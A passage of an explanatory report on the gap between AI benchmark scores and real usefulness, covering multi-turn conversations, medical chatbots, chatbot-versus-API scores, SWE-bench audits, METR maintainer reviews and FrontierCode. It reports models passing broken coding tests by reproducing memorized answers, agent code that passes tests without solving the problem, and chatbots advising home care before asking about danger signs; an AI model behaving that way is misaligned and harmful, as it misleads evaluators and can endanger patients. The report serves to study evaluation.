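GPT-4o went from losing to winning when context was added. But the human evaluators' preferences barely changed when only they had the context, and flipped only when the models had it too and could write a reply for that user. The human results are therefore better evidence that the models differ in how well they use context than that evaluators misjudge generic replies. The first human result is also uncertain, because 49% against 40% is about 40 wins against 33.

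People's preference also flipped in a second pair, Gemma 2 and Jamba 1.5. In the third pair, people preferred Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Llama 3.1 throughout. Context made evaluators agree with one another more often, by 3 to 11 percentage points among LLM judges and 3 to 9 among people, but the increase among people was statistically significant in only one of six comparisons.

When a model has no context about the user, its reply may still suit some people better than others. Malaviya and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to rate how well GPT-4o's default replies suited different kinds of user. Gemini rated the replies as best suited to people in Western cultures, people with middle or high incomes, and young or middle-aged adults. Human ratings agreed only moderately with Gemini's on age and culture, and weakly on income.

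### When the facts arrive one at a time

Malaviya and colleagues gave the models all the context at once. In a conversation, context usually arrives in pieces, which is much harder for a model even when it ends up with the same information. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) showed this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* by cutting each of 600 ordinary benchmark tasks into pieces they call shards.

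In one word problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he needs 60 for a snowball fight. He gains 12 an hour, so he needs five hours. In the sharded version, the user first asks only how long until Jay is ready. Later messages give his speed and his target, and the melting can come last. A model that answers as soon as it has the speed and the target will give three hours, and then has to abandon that answer when the user mentions the melting.

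GPT-4o-mini played the user, revealing at most one shard of the task per message and choosing whichever fitted the conversation best. Laban and colleagues tested 15 models on six kinds of task, including writing code, querying databases and summarizing documents, and ran each task ten times in each format. Average performance was 39% lower in the sharded conversations than when models got the full task at once. GPT-4.1's score, for example, fell from 91.7% to 70.7% in mathematics and from 93.0% to 46.0% in database queries.

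To check whether cutting the tasks into shards had itself lowered performance, Laban and colleagues also gave the models all the shards in one message, as a list. The models then performed 95.1% as well as they had with the original wording, so nearly all of the loss came from spreading the information over several turns.

The ten runs let them separate two ways of getting worse. If $S$ is the set of scores a model gets on repeated runs of one task, then

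$$A = \text{percentile}_{90}(S), \qquad U = \text{percentile}_{90}(S) - \text{percentile}_{10}(S).$$

Aptitude is how well a model does on its good runs, and unreliability is the gap between its good runs and its bad ones. In sharded conversations, aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%, leaving an average gap of about 50 points between good and bad runs of the same task. The models could often still do the task, but a user had little way of knowing whether a given conversation would go well.

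Laban and colleagues attribute the problem to models answering too early, filling in missing facts with assumptions, and then sticking to their first attempt. Long replies made this worse because they tend to contain more assumptions. The two reasoning models in the study, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, wrote replies a third longer than those of the other models and did no better. Repeating all the user's earlier messages at every turn raised GPT-4o's average on four of the tasks from 59.1% to 65.3%, still far below the 93.0% it scored when given the full task at once.

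The simulation is harder than real use in one way and easier in others. Few real users reveal exactly one fact per message, although GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became unreliable even when the task came in just two pieces. But the simulated user never changed what it asked for and eventually supplied every fact, and the model got credit if any of its attempts was right. Laban and colleagues think models would do worse in real conversations.

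Newer models have improved somewhat. When Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward, the average drop shrank from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* (February 2026). Some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python programming. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (September 2026) found that all five models it tested still lost between 14 and 22 points, and that the models that did best with the full task did not always lose the least. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found the same kind of drop in systems that look up documents before answering, but part of that loss occurs because splitting a question into pieces also changes which documents the search returns.

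*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) tested models on real patients' follow-up questions. GPT-5 scored 75.2 out of 100 on the first question and 59.0 on the next, while the weaker GPT-4o went from 58.2 to 50.2. By the third question, GPT-5's lead had shrunk from 17 points to about 9. This is weaker evidence than the sharded tests because follow-up questions may be harder than opening ones. Still, it suggests that a lead measured on first replies overstates the lead a patient would notice later in the conversation.

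### Asking before advising

In the sharded tests, the user eventually supplied every fact, whether or not the model asked. Real patients may not, as the Oxford trial showed. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, the August 2026 paper on the preformulation gap, tests whether models ask for missing facts.

The researchers wrote four cases that open with a vague, harmless-sounding message. In one, the patient is throwing up and thinks it may be food poisoning. In later messages, the patient mentions a "sugar problem", a skipped injection and strange breathing, which together suggest diabetic ketoacidosis. The researchers ran all four cases on three models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Nine of the 12 first replies gave advice on home care before the patient had answered any questions. When the patient reported a sore calf, all three models suggested treatment for a strained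 muscle before asking about the risk of a blood clot.

The researchers then repeated the cases with a short instruction to ask the most important questions first. The models asked sooner, and none of the 12 first replies now began with home care. But the scripts revealed the decisive facts on schedule whatever the model asked, so these runs couldn't show whether its questions would have uncovered them. In a further set of runs, a simulated patient disclosed medical facts only in reply to questions, up to a point where the script revealed the skipped insulin anyway. Before that point, the diabetes came up in one of three runs without the instruction and in none of the three with it.

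The models did better in the calf case, where the long car ride that pointed to a clot came up in all six runs. Every model also recognized the danger of the skipped insulin once the patient mentioned it, so their mistake was not asking about it.

The experiment used four cases and one run per model in each condition, so it can show that this failure happens but not how often. The researchers also scored the transcripts themselves. They point out that early advice isn't always unsafe. For example, a patient who sips water while answering questions comes to little harm. The worry is that a patient will read three paragraphs about food poisoning and close the chat before answering the questions.

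Three of the same researchers built a larger test, *CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026), which divides 500 cases into 1,059 stages. At each stage the model sees only what the patient has disclosed so far, and the stored answer is the best of four next actions: ask for more information, recommend self-care or monitoring, recommend non-urgent medical care, or recommend urgent care. This removes one flaw in the refund example, because the stored answer can now be to ask a question.

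Hua and colleagues tested 11 models on 269 of these stages. When the right action was to ask, the models did so only 19.0% of the time, or 33.5% with a brief instruction to be safe and action-oriented. Most often they recommended a non-urgent appointment instead. Accuracy without the instruction was 46.5% over all stages and 59.2% at the last stage of each case, when all the facts were in. With the instruction, it was 58.4% over all stages and 73.9% at the last. Some of the gain at the last stage may come from a different mix of right answers there. Even with the instruction, the models got every stage of a case right only 34.9% of the time.

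A single accuracy figure also hides whether a model tends to recommend too much care or too little. With the instruction, GPT-5.5 failed to recommend urgent care in only 9.8% of urgent cases, but it recommended professional care in 56.9% of the cases that called for self-care or a question. Gemini Pro recommended professional care in only 14.6% of those cases, but failed to recommend it in 63.7% of the cases that needed it. Which pattern is better depends on the patient and on how crowded the local clinic is, so this is another case where the prompt doesn't determine the right answer.

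The 19.0% is probably too low. A model's reply often mixes several actions, but the grader, GPT-5.5, had to reduce each reply to one. When someone wrote "I feel dizzy. What should I do?", ChatGPT gave self-care advice, then a list of warning signs, and then questions. Hua and colleagues also capped the length of replies, which could have cut off questions that came last. They estimate that the cap may have affected 14% of the replies written without the instruction. Two reviewers checked 120 of the grader's labels. One agreed with 95% of them and the other with 85%, and the second disagreed especially over truncated replies and replies that opened with questions. Still, a dizzy person could easily miss a question at the bottom of a long message, so there is a case for marking such replies down.

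### Advice that is safe for someone else

A reply can also be sound in general but wrong for the person who gets it. Fasting, for example, carries little risk for a healthy adult but serious risk for someone with an eating disorder. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) rated the same replies with and without knowledge of the user to measure how much this matters.

Researchers gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro general questions about health and money, based on Reddit posts. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice invented profiles of users with low, medium and high vulnerability. An LLM judge, OpenAI's o3, rated each reply from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), first for a generic user and then for a particular profile. Without a profile, the replies averaged about 5, or "safe". They scored 5 to 6 for low-vulnerability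 users, but about 3, or "somewhat unsafe", for high-vulnerability users, such as someone with a chronic illness, heavy debts and nobody to turn to.

The users in that study were fictional, but Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, applied the same seven-point scale to real conversations. They paid 1,252 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan to share all their past ChatGPT conversations, of which 15,555 were about health. For 5,657 of these, the user had revealed something relevant in an earlier conversation, such as a chronic condition or a medication. An LLM judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated each of these conversations once without that history and once with it.

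With the history, the share of high-risk conversations rose by 13 to 17 percentage points, depending on the country. In India it rose from 29.3% to 44.4%. About a quarter of the conversations that had looked low-risk became high-risk, while fewer than a tenth of the high-risk ones moved the other way. Conversations about fitness and lifestyle had looked fairly safe, but their high-risk share rose the most, by 26 to 30 points, to more than half. A weightlifting plan, for example, can look harmless to a judge who doesn't know that the user recently had surgery.

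Language models, not doctors, produced these ratings, and neither study followed what happened to anyone's health. Reading a list of someone's illnesses may also make the judge model rate any advice more cautiously. Giving it a different user's history would show how much of the change comes from this effect. The 5,657 conversations were also riskier than average, so the percentages don't apply to all health conversations.

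Roy Chowdhury and Garimella argue that in the high-risk cases they examined, the facts needed to avoid harm were usually in the user's history. But ChatGPT may not have had access to that history when it replied, since some of the conversations date from 2022 and a user may have disclosed the illness in a different chat. So the higher ratings show that the advice didn't suit the person, which matters just as much to them, but not that ChatGPT disregarded information it had.

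### The same model in a different product

The situation $s$ includes the product through which a person uses the model. Evaluators usually test a model through its API, an interface that lets a program send prompts and receive replies. Most people instead use a chatbot app, where the company adds hidden instructions, settings and tools such as web search.

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent the same prompts through the API and the chatbot apps. They tested seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on nine benchmarks, five times each. API scores were 3.4 percentage points higher on average, and repeated API runs agreed slightly more often (96.9% versus 94.8% in the apps). Some gaps were far larger, such as on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, where GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 19 points higher through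 the API than in ChatGPT.

For someone choosing between models, the order matters more than the exact scores. The correlation between the API and app rankings averaged only 0.52. It was 0.11 on MMLU, where all seven systems scored between about 92% and 96%, and 0.96 on a knowledge test where scores ranged from 12% to 63%. Only large differences between models carried over to the apps. The best models now score within a few points of each other on many benchmarks, so the differences people quote are often small.

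Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce the apps' behavior by changing the API settings. Adding versions of the companies' hidden instructions that had become public reduced the average absolute gap only from 6.5 to 6.4 points, so an outside evaluator can't easily correct for the difference. The gap may exist because the app and the API were running slightly different versions of a model, but the researchers couldn't check this.

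Web search can change whether ChatGPT or its matching API scores higher. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) compared the two on 401 questions about safety and social bias. Without search, the API was nearly three points more accurate on both benchmarks, but with search it scored 80.6% on the safety questions to ChatGPT's 84.4%.

The score also missed differences that a user would notice. When both versions searched the web, only about 4% of the pages they cited for a question were the same. Without search, 39.1% of the API's replies to the safety questions contained only the chosen option, compared with 1.5% of ChatGPT's. A bare letter earns the same mark as a letter with an explanation, even though it gives the user nothing to check.

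Both studies used multiple-choice or other standard test questions and excluded personal history, either by switching it off or by not logging in. In ordinary use, memory of earlier chats would be another difference between the model that evaluators test and the one people use.

### Could test items simply contain more context?

An obvious objection is that the test items are badly written. If the answer depends on where the user bought the ticket, the test author can add that detail to the prompt, and the answer key will be valid again.

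Adding the missing context to a question fixes much of this. The question has one right answer again, so a model no longer gets full marks for serving only the majority. If the refund question has two versions, one for each kind of ticket, a model that always answers A will score 50%. Malaviya and colleagues found that context can also help evaluators agree and show which model uses it better. This kind of test may be enough for a program that always sends complete information, such as a form with required fields.

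But an item that includes all the relevant facts can't test whether the model would have asked for them. The models in the food-poisoning case would have passed a complete version of the item and still failed the patient. It also can't test how well a model performs when the facts arrive gradually, which is where the models in Laban and colleagues' study lost the most performance.

Users would also have to write prompts like the ones in the test. Kempermann and colleagues examined this by adding one, three or five facts about the user to each prompt. They stopped at five because they assumed that few people would volunteer more in a first message. For highly vulnerable users, the safety rating rose from 3 to almost 4, but even with five facts it stayed about a point below the rating from a judge that didn't know the user. Users choosing the wrong facts doesn't seem to explain the gap. When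 regular users ranked the facts they would mention, their top five for health questions shared 4.5 facts on average with the professionals' top five, though the users might type something different in practice.

There are also too many kinds of user to list. The profiles in that study have 14 factors, such as income and debt. If each factor had only two possible values, there would be $2^{14}$, or 16,384, different profiles for every question.

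A better approach is to write the context down but keep it from the model until the model asks. Yue, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built tests of this kind in *Interactive Benchmarks*. In one, the model reads a short, puzzling story and has 20 turns in which to ask yes-or-no questions or propose an explanation. A second model, which has the solution, replies. Six models solved none of the 46 puzzles without asking questions. With questions, the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 30.4%, and the worst solved 4.3%. The limit on turns also gives each question a downside, as the extra turn did in the refund example, so a model can't do well by asking about everything.

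The puzzles are deliberately obscure, unlike most users' requests. Another test is closer to ordinary work. The model has to build a web page from an incomplete description, asking one yes-or-no question per round for 20 rounds. Although the models could ask any yes-or-no question, this raised scores by at most about four points out of 100 compared with a single round. The result is consistent with the food-poisoning case, where the models asked more questions without asking the right one.

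A test with hidden facts still needs a person or program to play the user convincingly. Its author also has to decide which facts each user has and how common each kind of user is. In the refund example, the shares were 60% and 40%. For a real chatbot, they would have to come from records of its users.

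## Why is code that passes its tests often not usable?

Passing a test should be most likely to mean that work is ready to use when the work is software. Much of what a user leaves unsaid is already in the project's files, where a model can look it up. The grading is also unusually strict, because a test suite runs the program and checks its behavior instead of comparing two pieces of text.

A unit test calls one piece of a program with a known input and compares the result with the expected one. For example, one task from stdlib-js, a large library of JavaScript functions, is to write a function that returns a section of a text. The function must count characters as a reader sees them, so a family emoji counts as one even though the computer stores it as several. The task has 26 tests. One calls the function on "hello" with positions 0 and 3, which should return "hel". Another calls it on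 an empty text, which should return an empty result. A function passes if it returns the expected result in every test, regardless of how it is written.

Maintainers, who decide which changes to merge into a project, look at more than whether the tests pass. They have to maintain the code for years, so they check whether a stranger could read it, whether it follows the project's conventions, whether it has its own documentation and tests, and whether it interferes with other code. For example, a fix might pass every test but copy thirty lines from another file instead of calling the existing function. The next person to find a bug in those lines will probably correct only one copy.

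### Developers who slowed down

In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial with 16 experienced developers, who worked through 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or barred AI tools for each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used a code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%. They took 19% longer with it, but afterwards still believed it had made them 20% faster.

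A larger METR trial that began in August 2025 suggested a speed-up instead. Returning developers took about 18% less time with AI and new recruits about 4% less, although both margins of error included no effect. METR suspected that the true speed-up was larger, because some developers declined to take part rather than work without AI, and others held back the tasks for which they most wanted it. The earlier 19% slowdown therefore applies to early-2025 tools used by people who already knew the code, and is a poor guide to the tools of late 2026.

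This was still puzzling at the time because Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone, succeeded about half the time on METR's own test tasks that take a person an hour. Many tasks in the trial were about that long.

### Fifteen submissions, none ready to merge

One possible explanation is that automatic tests leave much of the work unchecked. METR's *Research Update*, from August 2025, examined this using 18 tasks from the trial, 15 from stdlib-js and three from Hypothesis, a Python testing tool. The tasks had taken human maintainers an average of 1.3 hours each. An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted them without seeing the tests, and its code passed them all 38% of the time (±19 percentage points). METR's researchers reviewed 15 of the submissions by hand and judged that none could be merged as submitted.

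Eleven of the 15 submissions behind that zero had failed the tests anyway, so the finding depends on the other four. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had missing or substandard documentation, three broke the project's formatting or typing rules, and two had other problems, such as code that was hard to read. In one, the core function was wrong even though the tests had passed. Apart from errors in the core function, these problems were about as common in the submissions that passed as in those that failed. With so few cases this is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that the test result is a poor guide to the rest of the work.

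METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes, about a third of the time the original work took, to make each of the four passing submissions mergeable. Each would need at least 15 minutes. The average estimate for all 15 submissions was 42 minutes, which implies about 48 for those that failed.

On these figures, repairing the agent's draft takes 36 minutes less than writing the code from scratch (42 minutes against 78), but the time spent briefing the agent and any extra time spent understanding its code must be subtracted from that saving. METR's reviewers describe their estimates as very rough, and they made them with the finished human version beside them, which a developer with a new problem would not have. So the repair work could plausibly account for part of the slowdown, but four passing submissions are too few to tell how much.

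Both projects are also large and mature, with hundreds of contributors and demanding standards. Code that passes the tests may be entirely usable for someone who wants a script to rename holiday photos, because it doesn't need to meet the documentation rules of stdlib-js.

### Asking the maintainers themselves

METR's researchers were not maintainers of the projects whose code they judged. In March 2026, METR published a larger study that fixed this by having four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) review the code. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes, of which 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The changes came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 items. The maintainers did not know who or what had written each change. Nobody had asked the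 agents to write tests, so METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing ones, which favored the models.

Maintainers can be fussy or inconsistent, so a rejection doesn't always mean that a change is bad. To allow for this, METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had really merged in the past. The maintainers would have merged only 68% of them again. METR therefore divided the merge rate for AI-written changes by 0.68:

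$$\text{adjusted merge rate} = \frac{\text{merge rate for AI-written changes}}{\text{merge rate for past human changes}}.$$

If a model passes the tests on 58 of 100 items and maintainers would merge 23 of those changes, the gap between passing and merging is $58 - 23 = 35$ points before the correction. These numbers are close to the averages that METR's results imply. The correction raises the merge rate to $23 / 0.68 \approx 34$ and narrows the gap to about 24 points, which is METR's main result. It also lowers the share of passing changes that maintainers reject from about 60% to a little over 40%, which METR rounds up to "roughly half" in its summary.

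The correction assumes that maintainers judge good AI-written changes as strictly as good human ones. That seems reasonable because they didn't know which was which, although they may have recognized a few of the human changes from the project's history. The 68% is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 changes. Its standard margin of error runs from about 55% to 81%. In the example above, that would put the corrected gap anywhere from 16 to 30 points, so the gap is real, but 24 points is a rough estimate of its size.

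The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting changes. Some changes had poor code quality, such as wordiness or a disregard for the project's standards. Others broke code elsewhere in the project, and others did not properly solve the reported problem. The last two are functional failures that the tests missed, so code that passes its tests does not always work.

The mix of reasons for rejecting code changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more changes that passed without solving the problem. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, test scores clearly improved, but the share of changes that maintainers would merge barely moved. Many failures did become less serious and easier to repair, because the code now passed the tests and was only poor in quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially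 worse than that of the Anthropic models.

METR notes that the agents in the study got one attempt, whereas a human contributor normally gets comments and revises the work. Better instructions might also have solved many of the problems with style and standards. METR therefore does not treat the result as a fixed limit on what the models can do. It warns only against reading a benchmark score as the share of real problems an agent will solve without further help.

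The evidence about change over time is weaker still. Across the five models, the adjusted merge rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, which would widen the gap between them. But the uncertainty was large, and the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year when METR counted only models that were the best available at their release. In scikit-learn, the trend was reversed.

### Tests that reject working code

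The tests described so far were too lenient. Tests can also be too strict, and the same test suite can be both. This was one reason OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. Its researchers had picked out 138 items that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six experienced engineers examine each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these items.

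The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited items, was a test that accepted only one way of writing the solution. In an item from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the reported problem is that diagrams leave out some information about data types. The human programmer solved it with a new function named `get_annotation`, and the tests load that function by name. That name isn't in the report, so a model that solves the problem with a function called anything else fails before the tests check its output.

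In another 18.8% of the items, the tests checked for things that weren't in the task description. For example, one human-written change to the mathematics library SymPy fixed three separate problems. The benchmark describes only one of them to the model but tests all three. Models often made the requested fix and failed the tests for the other two.

About 82 items, or a sixth of the benchmark, are flawed. If a model could not pass any of them fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%, close to the best published score of 80.9%.

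Some models passed the unfair tests because they had seen the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 items that OpenAI had classed as almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests require an option called `edit_only`, which the task doesn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django had added an option of that name in about version 4.1. When the researchers gave it a fragment of the Django login problem described earlier, it reproduced the fix. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the task and solution of another item from little more than its identification number. A model that has memorized the original code can use the exact name the test expects, while one that works out an equally good solution fails, so memory helps most on the items with the worst tests.

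The METR study seems to conflict with these audits partly because the two teams examined different things. METR's maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 items, and found a valid change for only one item. Many of those changes were presumably wrong regardless of whether the tests were sound. OpenAI's engineers looked for tests that could reject a correct solution, on items chosen because a strong model had trouble with them. With only 27 items in METR's sample, the true share with a valid change could also be several times higher than the maintainers found.

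OpenAI at first recommended a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its 731 public tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. Engineers marked 249 tasks as broken, while AI agents, with a final check by a researcher, marked 200.

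Some tests were too strict, but others checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers named this second problem as the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks. The pass rate is also a hint of it, because if only about 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that scores 80.3% must be passing some of the broken ones.

Errors in opposite directions partly cancel in the total. If $a$ is the share of a model's solutions that are truly acceptable, $\alpha$ the share of bad ones that pass and $\beta$ the share of good ones that fail, the expected score is

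$$S = a(1-\beta) + (1-a)\,\alpha.$$

With $a = 0.5$ and both error rates at 20%, the score is 50%. That total is correct, but one verdict in five is wrong, and if a developer merged every change that passed, one in five of those changes would be bad.

### A benchmark that asks whether a maintainer would merge

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark meant to reduce both kinds of error. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, which has 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 maintainers wrote the tasks for their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each task. The instructions are about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, and the agent has to infer the rest from the project and its written guidelines, as a new human contributor would.

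The grader is a rubric that combines several methods. Ordinary tests check that the change works, and commands check that the project still builds and meets its formatting rules. Another check runs the agent's own tests on the original, faulty code, where they should fail, because a test that passes both before and after the fix hasn't detected the fault. Limits on which files may change, and by how much, catch needless rewriting. A language model reviews readability and design against the maintainer's written criteria. For some complex tasks, a language model also adapts the tests to the names the agent chose, which directly addresses the `get_annotation` problem.

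Maintainers label some criteria as blockers, meaning that they would refuse to merge a change that failed them. If $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $c_i$ is 1 when the change meets it and 0 otherwise, then

$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the change fails any blocker,} \\[4pt] \dfrac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_i w_i} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In one task, the agent has to create a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, and use it for every warning the program prints. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through the new function and printed the rest directly to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, but if someone later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, only the first line of the warning will go there. The maintainer made this flaw a blocker, so the solution scores zero.

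Each task's author tests the rubric by trying to get a good mark with a deliberately bad solution, then writing a valid solution unlike the official one to see whether it fails. Lu and colleagues report an 81% improvement over SWE-Bench Pro, but they describe it in one place as fewer false passes and in another as fewer wrong verdicts of any kind.

The second version, released in October 2026, draws on 55% more projects than version 1.1 and has 43% more blockers per task, and its official solutions change 89% more lines of code, according to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026). It also puts more weight on thoroughness, which means doing what the request implies but doesn't state. For example, if a user reports a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a neighboring part, the agent should fix both. A grader can check this kind of contextual appropriateness because the fact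 missing from the request is in the codebase.

The table gives the scores that Cognition published at launch, in percent, with each model at its best setting.

| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5 | 54.6 | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8 | 53.3 | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6 | 47.6 | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3 | 47.5 | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3 | 47.0 | 22.7 |
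| SWE-2 | 23.9 | 50.0 | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3 | 43.9 | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7 | 44.2 | 26.5 |

The gap between the models' scores grew from no more than 11 points on the older version to 28 on the new one. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 has since scored 49.1%, the best result in its comparison.

The share of changes that clear every blocker is at least as high as the 49.1% score, because a change that clears them all can still lose points for style. The score therefore should not be read as the share of changes that a maintainer would merge. If changes that cleared every blocker earned 80% of the points on average, a score of 49.1% would mean that about 61% of all changes cleared every blocker. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an outside description of the previous version, notes that Cognition reports this pass rate separately.

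FrontierCode avoids part of this problem because its grader covers most of what METR's reviewers had to check by hand and is less likely to fail a correct solution over a name. However, maintainers don't review the individual changes. They contribute their judgment to the rubric in advance, and a language model, which has its own weaknesses, then applies some of that rubric. Cognition has kept the tasks private so that models can't learn them, but this also makes it harder for outsiders to audit them as OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified. Cognition also sells a coding agent, so an independent check would be valuable. The obvious check is to repeat METR's study by giving maintainers changes that FrontierCode passed, mixed with human ones, and counting how many they would merge.

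Reviewers may also hold code to a higher standard than human contributors had to meet. METR's maintainers would have rejected about a third of the human changes that their own projects had accepted. In 80% of the tasks in FrontierCode 2.0, the official solution differs from the change that the project merged, often because reviewers found subtle faults in the merged change. Cognition reported a security hole in one such change to the project's maintainers. Correcting these faults does make the answer key better.

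The blockers also hide how much work a rejected change still needs. METR's rough estimates of repair time separated a 15-minute fix from a longer one, but FrontierCode gives both zero. Claude Opus 4.8's change was nearly finished, and a maintainer could ask in a single comment for the whole warning to go through `LOG_WARNING()`, but the change gets the same score as an empty file.

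## Can a less accurate assistant be more useful?

An assistant that makes more mistakes can still cost its users less if the mistakes are easier to notice and repair. Leaving aside AI systems that repair their own mistakes, the expected cost of errors per task is the error rate, $e$, times the expected cost of a single error from the first section:

$$e\,\big[\,d\,r + (1-d)\,L\,\big].$$

Here $d$ is the chance that the user notices an error (called $q$ earlier), $r$ is still the cost of repair, and $L$ is the loss if nobody notices (called $h$ earlier).

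Take an invented example with two assistants. Repairing an error takes 10 minutes, and an error that nobody notices wastes 120.

| Assistant | Error rate | Share of errors users notice | Cost of errors per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 20% | 4.9 minutes |
| B | 10% | 90% | 2.1 minutes |

The sum for A is 0.05 × (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 120). B makes twice as many errors, but its sum is less than half of A's because only 10 of its errors per thousand tasks go undetected, compared with 40 of A's.

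Users might still prefer A, because over a hundred tasks they would notice about nine mistakes by B and only one by A. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) planted errors in AI-generated diagrams and found that their 577 participants used the AI less when they saw more errors. So an assistant can lose users because its mistakes are easy to see.

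### The cost of checking

People often notice errors because they check, and they have to check the right answers too. If checking takes $v$ minutes per task, the total cost is

$$v + e\,\big[\,d\,r + (1-d)\,L\,\big].$$

If users spend equally long checking A and B, B is still faster overall. But if catching B's errors requires three extra minutes on every answer, B takes 5.1 minutes to A's 4.9, making A faster. The two take the same time when B needs 2.8 extra minutes of checking.

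The more accurate assistant is also more useful when its error rate is near zero, because there are few errors left to notice. If users still notice only 20% of A's errors, they lose $98e$ minutes per task with A, where $e$ is its error rate. That is less than the 2.1 minutes they lose with B once A's error rate is under about 2.1%, even if checking B takes no time.

So far, the checking time has been fixed, but users can choose how long to check. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, borrows a model from the theory of searching for lost objects. If a draft contains an error, finding it takes $\kappa$ minutes on average, and the chance of having found it after $V$ minutes is $1 - \exp(-V/\kappa)$. The first moments of checking therefore find an error at a rate of $e/\kappa$ per minute, and each find saves $L - r$. Checking is worthwhile only if the error rate is above

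$$e^{*} = \frac{\kappa}{L - r}.$$

Above that threshold, the best checking time is $\kappa \ln(e/e^{*})$, and the share of tasks with an undetected error is always $e^{*}$. In this model, a more accurate assistant saves the user time but doesn't reduce undetected errors until it is so accurate that checking is no longer worthwhile. Making errors easier to find reduces both the number that go undetected and the total cost.

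Suppose A's errors take five minutes to find on average and B's take one. The best checking time is then about half a minute for A and 2.4 minutes for B. Including checking, the total time lost per task is 6.0 minutes with A and 4.4 with B. B is still better, but A would be better without any checking if its error rate fell below about 3.7%.

But a user would need evidence before they could safely stop checking. In Lijo's example, an undetected error wastes ten hours, so the threshold error rate is 0.85%. To be 95% confident that an assistant is below that threshold, someone would have to check 352 drafts of that kind of work and find no errors.

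Users who overestimate an assistant's accuracy check its work too little. Suppose errors take five minutes to find and a user thinks they are ten times rarer than they are. In Lijo's model, that user finishes about 12 minutes sooner but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the time lost to missed errors is counted. This assumes that the assistant errs on more than 8.5% of tasks. A study that measured time only until the user handed in the work would record only the time saved.

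Lijo tested the idea on an AI reviewer, not on people. When the reviewer's instructions gave a tenth of the drafter's true error rate, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when they gave the true rate. It also let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. But the reviewer tended to check everything or nothing, whereas the model predicts a gradual change.

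Some evidence from document work also suggests that a slightly less accurate tool can need less checking. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) ran four language models on six tasks from regulated finance, such as extracting the terms of a fund. The models got 96.2% of items right with plain instructions, and 94.8% when they also had to cite a source and state their confidence. Ahuja then calculated how much a reviewer would have to inspect to keep the remaining errors within 1% of items. The reviewer would have to inspect all of the plain output, because nothing in it shows which items are more likely to be wrong. With stated confidence, the reviewer could start with the least confident items and stop after 49%.

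That is a large saving for 1.4 points of accuracy, but it isn't fully dependable. The limit held in only 17 of 20 set-ups on new cases, and stated confidence only weakly predicted which items were wrong. Ahuja also didn't time human reviewers, and the calculation assumes they catch every error they inspect.

### Accept the answer or do the task alone

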